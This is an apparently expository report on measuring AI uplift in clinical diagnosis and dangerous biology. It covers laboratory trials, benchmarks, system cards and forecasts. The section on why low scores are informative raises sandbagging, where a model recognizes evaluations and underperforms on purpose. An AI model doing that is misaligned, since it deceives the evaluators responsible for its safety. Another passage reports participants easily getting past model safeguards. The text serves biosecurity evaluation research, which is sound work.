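### Agents that gather facts or act

An agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, could eliminate stages of the workflow instead of improving them. Microsoft's system for diagnosing difficult cases on a budget chooses its own questions and tests. It works step by step and simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). It diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

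Such a system decides what to find out, so it no longer depends on a clinician to notice which facts matter and type them in. Gathering those facts can still fail, but a simulation doesn't show this because every question gets an answer and every test gets done. A real patient may forget when the pain began, and somebody still has to draw the blood.

If an agent also acts on its conclusions, for example by ordering a drug, nobody has to consult it or follow its advice. Suppose the tool in the example gathers every fact it needs and decides every case itself. With 90% accuracy, it makes 10 errors per 100 visits where the clinicians made 20, which prevents 5 harms per 1,000 visits on the same assumptions. With 99% accuracy, it makes 1 error per 100 visits and prevents 9.5 harms per 1,000. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore nearly doubles the benefit. The same increase added only about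 a tenth when a clinician had to consult the tool and follow its advice, in a calculation that ignored the errors the advice caused.

The gain comes with the loss of a safeguard, because no clinician is there to reject the agent's wrong decisions. The agent also has to be accurate in everything it does, from the first question to the prescription, and an exam score does not measure that. In KlinikeBench, GPT-5.3-codex usually named the correct diagnosis but rarely completed all the required actions. With a clinician in charge, some of those omissions would not have harmed the patient, because the clinician would have ordered the missing test anyway.

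## Measuring dangerous uplift in biology

Like the laypeople in the Oxford trial, a beginner who wants to misuse biology may not notice a model's mistakes. To find out how much models help in practice, researchers have compared people who had them with people who had only the internet. The models helped a great deal with written tasks, but any gain was much smaller in two laboratory trials, which used models from 2025 or earlier.

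### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that many of the questions include images and that the answers are supposed to be impossible to find online. Many questions also draw on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words.

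Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them in early 2025, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%.

The experts' average looks low partly because of the scoring. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker earns credit only by marking all the true statements and none of the false ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time, if the errors were independent. The average therefore greatly understates what the experts knew, but the same rule applied to o3, which still beat nearly all of them.

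The test has the same weakness as the licensing exam, because an expert has already described the problem in technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory may not realize that anything has gone wrong, let alone know which details to give the model.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores translate into practical help. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

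The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group could read websites and watch videos, but the researchers blocked its access to language models. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The instructions gave only the goal, so participants had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

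The main result was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The success rates below for individual tasks come from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
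| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks (P = 0.759). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the model group about 76% of the time.

With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on completion, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

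### Pooled results and partial progress

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that language models help at all at 85.5%. If 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with language models, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

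The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Its upper limit is still the most useful number for an evaluator. Given that limit, a fivefold increase on such tasks is very unlikely, but a smaller increase could still be large enough to matter.

The model group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has completed the earlier ones. In an analysis that treats progress through each task as a whole, the probability that the models helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

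The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone. But this was one of several comparisons, and it excludes people who dropped out.

The danger of partial progress depends on whether the person would go on to finish. Someone who got further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial ended too early to show this. Participants had 156 hours to work, about four full-time weeks, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined person would have more time, but would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one continuous procedure, all of which the researchers left out of the trial.

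### The pilot study at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier, far smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1.

On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A chemical test confirmed that three people with o1 and two without it had made the intended product. A difference of one person is no evidence of an effect. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them.

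The researchers learned more from watching the participants, including two problems that a test of knowledge would not reveal. In a preliminary version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This stopped with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Novices working at a computer

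In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. "Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using several leading models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer tasks under only one of these conditions.

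With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, adds that 17% is still low competence.

Even so, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The novices may also have had more time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

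On most of the tests, however, the best model alone scored higher than novices who used models. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so novices apparently lost points by overruling correct answers, as the physicians in Goh and colleagues' first trial may have done. Novices with models clearly beat the best model on one general-knowledge test, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but Zhang and colleagues stopped using that test early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

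Models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that models would otherwise have helped mainly by finding the relevant information. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret. But if their explanation is right, uplift on written tasks depends heavily on whether the comparison group can find the right document.

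The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure counts participants whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence. Some of them may not have asked for anything the safeguards should have stopped.

### Biologists writing plans

People with some training are a more immediate concern than complete beginners. For its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defense 16 hours each to write a complete plan for a demanding virology procedure. Twelve used a version of the model without safeguards, and six had only the internet.

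The biologists with the model earned 64% of the available points on average, compared with 37% for the internet group, but nobody produced a complete plan. Graders also looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these on average, and the best contained two.

A plan can therefore earn many more points and still not work. If each of the 18 critical points independently had the average failure rate of 24%, fewer than one plan in 100 would avoid all 18 failures. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was a mean below 1.8 failures per plan. At a mean of 1.8, about 15% of plans would avoid every failure. Errors in real plans tend to cluster, so the true shares could be higher. But as the failure rate falls, the share of plans that avoid every failure can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

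Anthropic also had the model write five plans without a human participant. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists' plans, so the biologists do not seem to have corrected many of the model's mistakes. A perfect plan would still have to be carried out in the laboratory, and Anthropic notes that this kind of work is difficult even for experts.

### Why written and physical results differ

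The four studies used different people, tasks and measures:

| Study | Participants | Measure | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed all core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Los Alamos | 10 novices | Finished the procedure in two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% |
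| Anthropic | 18 biologists | Points for a written plan | 37% | 64% |

Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, although readers often compare them directly. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, the interval for Zhang and colleagues' result corresponds to a success rate 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, which slightly overlaps Hong and colleagues' laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Written tasks probably did benefit more than laboratory tasks, but by less than the direct comparison suggests.

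Differences in scoring explain some of the rest. Anthropic gave points for each good part of a plan, while Hong and colleagues' main measure counted only people who finished everything. If Anthropic had counted only complete plans, its trial would have shown no benefit either. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps, the model group was ahead. Evaluators who want to compare a written test with a laboratory trial should score each for both partial progress and completion.

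In a written task, a participant can hand in the model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory the participant has to carry it out, and an early mistake may ruin a result days later. If a novice gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 80% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds 11% of the time. If a model raises the rate for each step to 85%, the whole procedure succeeds 20% of the time. Small improvements can add up to a large one, but only if the model helps throughout, because wrong advice on a single step can cancel the benefit of all the others.

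The internet group in the Active Site trial also had time to learn over the eight weeks, and more than half of them taught themselves to grow cells using websites and videos. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, people without models hardly improved as they worked. Models add less when people can teach themselves, just as the chatbots in the Oxford trial added less because people without them could use the National Health Service's website.

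### Tacit knowledge or wrong advice

The most common explanation for the Active Site result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge that a chatbot cannot supply. Hong and colleagues find some support for this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a video can show how to handle a sample or what healthy cells look like. Belief in the models' usefulness also fell among participants who used them and rose among those without access to them.

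But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Growing cells depends on careful handling and a trained eye, so the researchers had expected it to be difficult for novices. It was one of the easier tasks, and the one in which models helped most clearly. Models helped least with assembling DNA. That task begins with choosing a joining method and the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

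Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this task more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis instead classified people by what they used in their last attempt.

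| Stage of the DNA task, model group | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work seem like the main obstacle. Among the 29 who could have succeeded, the rate was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' frequent wrong advice partly caused the poor results.

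By the same numbers, removing either obstacle would have at least doubled the success rate, so neither explanation is enough on its own. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32% instead of 16%. If people had made the same choices but nobody had failed at the bench, 29 would have finished, or 38%. The 32% is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more capable at the bench.

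A wrong choice can also result from a poor prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed poorly with low-quality prompts, and a novice may not know what a good prompt needs. The laypeople in the Oxford trial had the same trouble describing their symptoms. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But they report that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended incorrect materials, which poor prompting alone does not explain.

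Missing tacit knowledge can explain why so few people in either group succeeded, since both groups lacked laboratory experience. Wrong advice can explain a different result, that the group with models did no better at assembling DNA than the group without them. Good advice might still have failed to help people who could not carry it out, but many of these participants never received good advice or never used it.

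### How long laboratory skills take to learn

Even if tacit knowledge was an obstacle in the trial, it may not protect against misuse for long. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, by their estimate, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years of practice.

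Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that people can readily acquire these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms.

Those students mostly had teachers and equipped laboratories, so their success is weak evidence about someone working alone. The Active Site trial is a better test. About 80% of the novices learned to measure small volumes accurately and about 60% learned to grow cells, which supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Only 6% completed all the core tasks, so basic skills were not enough in the time available. Both results fit Jia and colleagues' estimate that whole procedures take weeks to months to learn. Evaluators should therefore not treat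 inexperience as a fixed barrier, since a patient person can overcome much of it without a model.

### Newer models and trained users

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts and cope much better with poorly written prompts, which removes part of one obstacle. By the calculation above, correct advice might raise success at assembling DNA to as much as 32%. But the reanalysis tests the advice, not what novices do with it, and someone who has assembled the DNA still has to produce the virus, which only 18% of the model group managed.

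Other recent results suggest that models can give better advice, but don't establish how much it would help. OpenAI describes a project in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for assembling DNA, then used the results of new experiments to suggest further improvements. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. Its developers report that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short. The benchmark is closer to real laboratory work than exam questions are, but like the licensing exam, it tests the model alone.

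In 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggests that the model had made up for the missing expertise. But with only six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if every ranking were equally likely. All the teams also had the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

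Anthropic also asked five teams using the same model to write plans for causing a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Here, too, self-reports are a poor substitute for a comparison group. During the tests of Mythos Preview, several experts had the impression that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be because people don't notice errors outside their own field.

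None of these exercises replaces a laboratory trial, and no trial comparable to Active Site's seems to have tested 2026 models yet. Active Site intends to repeat its study as models improve, and suggests extending the method to people with more training, such as PhD students. The forum discussion *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* also considers testing more highly trained people. Trained biologists have the bench skills the novices lacked and are more likely to spot bad advice. They may also need less help, as the physicians did, so their uplift could be smaller than a novice's even if they come much closer to completing a dangerous project.

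## What a knowledge test can and cannot show about dangerous uplift

By the summer of 2025, when Active Site ran its laboratory trial with novices, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored nearly all the experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test. People forecasting the trial's result, like safety evaluators, had to judge from such scores how much a model would help people in the lab. Most forecasters expected the novices to get far more help than they did.

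### Predictions of the Active Site result

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about what they expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

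| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their largest error was expecting more than four times as many novices to succeed with the internet alone as actually did. Their median forecasts implied that models would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' implied that it would double. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be partly due to chance.

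The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's result and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

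These small revisions are defensible, because laboratory accidents count towards the total and causing an outbreak takes much more than completing three tasks. The respondents made much larger revisions to their estimates of whether novices could produce a virus from start to finish. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. By their estimates, a tenfold rise in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, would raise the risk about fourfold.

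### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would substantially help a novice cause serious harm. A dangerous model needs the relevant knowledge, so it scores high on a knowledge test 95% of the time. But knowledge alone does not make a model dangerous, and harmless models score high 40% of the time. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 models.

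| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Harmless models | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Share that are dangerous | 50% | 3% | 30% |

A low score nearly settles the matter, while a high score leaves the evaluator with an even chance. The same calculation for a high score, written as a formula, is

P(dangerous | high score) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50.

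A rise from 30% to 50% is still a good reason for concern.

A low score is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely get one. A dangerous model might score low because the testers prompted it badly, or because it recognized the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about sandbagging on the biology tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model, which showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor. If 30% of dangerous models scored low instead of 5%, a model with a low score would have an 18% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%.

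High scores also stop being informative once every model gets one. If 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones score high, a high score raises an evaluator's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 31%. Tests of whether a model can beat experts are close to this point. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against roughly 22% for experts, and its predecessor scored only about three points lower. An evaluator could set a higher bar on this test, but nobody has established what score marks the start of real danger.

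A model that does well on one biology test usually does well on the others, so four more high scores add little to the first. An evaluator who mistakenly treated all five scores as independent evidence would raise the 30% to 97%.

The same reasoning applies to trials that find no effect. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who gave a doubling and no effect a 50% chance each before the trial should still give a doubling about a 40% chance after the result. If the comparison is instead between a tripling and no effect, the chance of a tripling falls from 50% to about 22%, because the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect that large.

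### How far the analogy with medicine goes

A novice in a laboratory has more to gain from a model than a physician does, but medical trials with less skilled users had mixed results. Medical students improved greatly with GPT-4o, while laypeople in the Oxford trial did worse with chatbots than without them. Someone who wants to misuse biology may start out as unskilled as the laypeople, but can spend months learning and become more like the students.

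Such a person also has reasons to persist that a busy doctor lacks. Physicians opened SHAKED less often as their shifts went on, whereas a determined attacker would keep using a helpful tool and try again after failing. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who misunderstands a procedure may repeat the same mistake. But a laboratory gives quicker feedback than a clinic, because dead cells are easy to notice.

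Clinical work and dangerous uplift are most alike in that both depend on a chain of steps. In both, good advice achieves nothing if the person cannot carry it out, and a knowledge test does not measure whether they can.

### Rare successes

A hospital cares about a tool's average effect, so one that prevents a few treatment failures per 1,000 patients may be worth buying even though most patients notice no difference. But an average may not show whether anybody succeeds, which is what matters to someone assessing misuse.

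Suppose that one novice in 100 has the talent and patience to gain greatly from a model, and the other 99 gain nothing. The chance that a group of 77 people, the size of Active Site's model group, contains no such person is

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46.

If one person in 100 would gain greatly from a model's help, the group would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Even if the group of 77 did include one, a single extra success would raise its success rate by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Yet at the same rate, ten of every 1,000 people with bad intentions would gain greatly.

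A larger trial is an expensive way to find such people. Researchers could instead recruit those most likely to succeed, train them longer in using models and pay them a bonus for finishing. Longer training could have been useful in the Active Site trial, where 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. A trial of selected participants would overestimate the effect on a typical novice, but that is acceptable for judging misuse because a typical novice is not the main worry.

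### Novices or trained biologists

Some biosecurity writers think trials with novices study the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a researcher at an Army biodefense laboratory. Trained people can also use a model before it is good enough to guide a beginner, so a trial with them would give earlier warning.

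A model may raise a trained person's chance of completing a procedure more than a novice's, even if it improves the novice's success at each step more. Suppose a procedure has ten independent steps. If a model raises a novice's success rate at each step from 60% to 75%, the novice's chance of completing the procedure rises from 0.6% to 5.6%. If it raises a trained biologist's success rate at each step from 90% to 95%, the biologist's chance rises from 35% to 60%. The biologist gains 25 percentage points and the novice gains five.

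The main reply is that there are far more novices. If one American in a million would attempt a biological attack, the expected number of attackers is about 300 in the whole population but 0.2 among the 200,000 people with biology doctorates. With the ten-step procedure, the model would then add about 15 successes among the novices and 0.05 among the biologists. But this conclusion depends heavily on the procedure's length. With 40 steps and the same success rates, the model would add 0.003 successes among the novices and 0.02 among the biologists. The reply also assumes that training is unrelated to motive or opportunity, and that groups cannot recruit the skills they lack.

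Novice trials are still useful despite both arguments, but researchers can learn little about people with a biology degree from a trial that finds no uplift among novices. Testing trained people is harder because their starting levels vary widely, as between a new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years' experience. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each participant does one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order. Researchers can then compare each person's performance with and without the model.

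### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeating such trials about every six months. Developers would still test every model with benchmarks, and the trials would show what the benchmark scores mean in practice. An eight-week trial is too long to run before each release, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

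The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. By Righetti's estimate, the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to make, and another well-known biology benchmark cost $2.9 million. Benchmarks meant to show that models cannot yet beat experts also lose much of their value within months. Staffing a trial is therefore harder than funding it, since four people had to work on this one for over a year. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

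Righetti accepts that the plan works only if a developer can respond to a bad result. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The evidence on open-weight models therefore has to be gathered before release.

The trials are also too small to detect modest effects. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes about 72 people per group by the formula used for the Kenyan clinics, so a trial like Active Site's is just large enough. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 per group. After learning the 2025 result, the survey's respondents expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, trials of the same size would probably keep finding no significant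 effect for years while the true effect grew. Pooling the results and counting partial progress would help, provided the trials all use the same tasks.

### Safeguards before proof

Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. A filter that detects dangerous requests takes a team of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for proof must either delay its next model or release it with a filter it has barely tested. Early use also gives the company time to reduce how often the filter blocks scientists with legitimate questions.

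Those false alarms are the strongest argument for waiting. In the invented example, half of the models with high scores are harmless, and strict filters on them would hinder research for no benefit. But missing a dangerous model would be far worse, because nobody can undo an outbreak, while a researcher who is refused can look elsewhere or apply for special access. It therefore makes sense to develop the filters early and let the evidence determine how strict they should be. Righetti suggests thinking in advance about which results would trigger their use, which would also make it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome trial result.

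### Tests that resemble laboratory work

Developers have begun to replace knowledge questions with tasks closer to what biologists do. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues criticize most biology benchmarks as narrow and purely knowledge-based, and offer 750 research tasks written by experts. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, its benchmark of routine laboratory tasks, from raw data because researchers usually choose clear images for their papers.

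*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether models can decide what to do next. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent receives a real laboratory's records up to a decision and must choose the next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something and 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

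GPT-6 Astra scores far above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it does not lack knowledge in general. But LabBench has no human scores for comparison, and it grades models against what a laboratory actually decided, which was not necessarily the best decision. Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, sells this kind of data and benefits if models appear to need more of it.

In a small follow-up, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. It then got all five right. In one task, the hint was to start with the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, and the model went from meeting 4 of 20 criteria to meeting 15. The people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and the model had only one try at each task. Still, a user who can supply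 such a sentence may get much more out of a model than one who cannot, which supports the case for testing trained people. Writing the hint about causes requires only general scientific training, which is far more common than expertise in virology.

A test that resembles real work can make a high score more informative, because fewer harmless models would pass it. Suppose 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones do well on such a test. A good result would raise the evaluator's estimate that a model is dangerous from 30% to 77%, compared with 50% after the knowledge test. However, the model works alone in all these benchmarks.

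### Evidence in 2026 system cards

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a model, and these cards now combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for its High threshold in biology and for the more serious Critical threshold, and lists others as informational only. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, covers tests of knowledge, troubleshooting and predicting experimental results. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview with expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help), two uplift trials and automated tests.

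Uplift trials can reveal progress that barely shows up on a knowledge test. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview matched or slightly exceeded earlier models on the Virology Capabilities Test. But plans that biologists wrote with it averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of the newer evaluations are hard to act on. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for a concerning result. In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to test whether the model would come up with new biological threats. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended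 biological threat ideation". This result is somewhat reassuring about people without specialized knowledge, whom the prompts were meant to imitate, but much less so about an expert who would question the model at length.

The final decision is a matter of judgement, not a formula. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and released it with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise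 develop such weapons.

Such wording is honest about the doubt, but outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the company means. "Limited" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 15%. A card would be easier to check if it gave a range for the effect and a result that would have changed the decision.

### Reading a claimed uplift result

The questions below are best asked in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest irrelevant.

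1. Did people do the task both with and without the model? If only the model took the test, the result is a benchmark score.
2. Did the researchers assign people to the groups at random?
3. What could the group without the model use? If it lacked videos, forums or key papers that a real attacker could find, the measured effect is probably too large.
4. Which model did participants use, and were its safeguards on? With safeguards on, the trial measures the help available from the released product. With them off, it measures what an attacker could get by defeating them.
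5. How much training did participants have, in biology and in using models? The result may not apply to people with more of either.
6. What counted as success, finishing the whole task or earning points for part of it?
7. How many people out of 100 succeeded in each group? An odds ratio alone does not answer this.
8. What is the largest effect that the interval allows? A hospital should look first at the lower end of the interval, and someone assessing danger at the upper end.
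9. Did the researchers choose this measure before they saw the data?
10. How far did the best participants get? A few people who came close to finishing may matter more than the average.
11. Have better models come out since? If so, a finding of no effect may already be out of date, while a finding of substantial uplift probably still stands.
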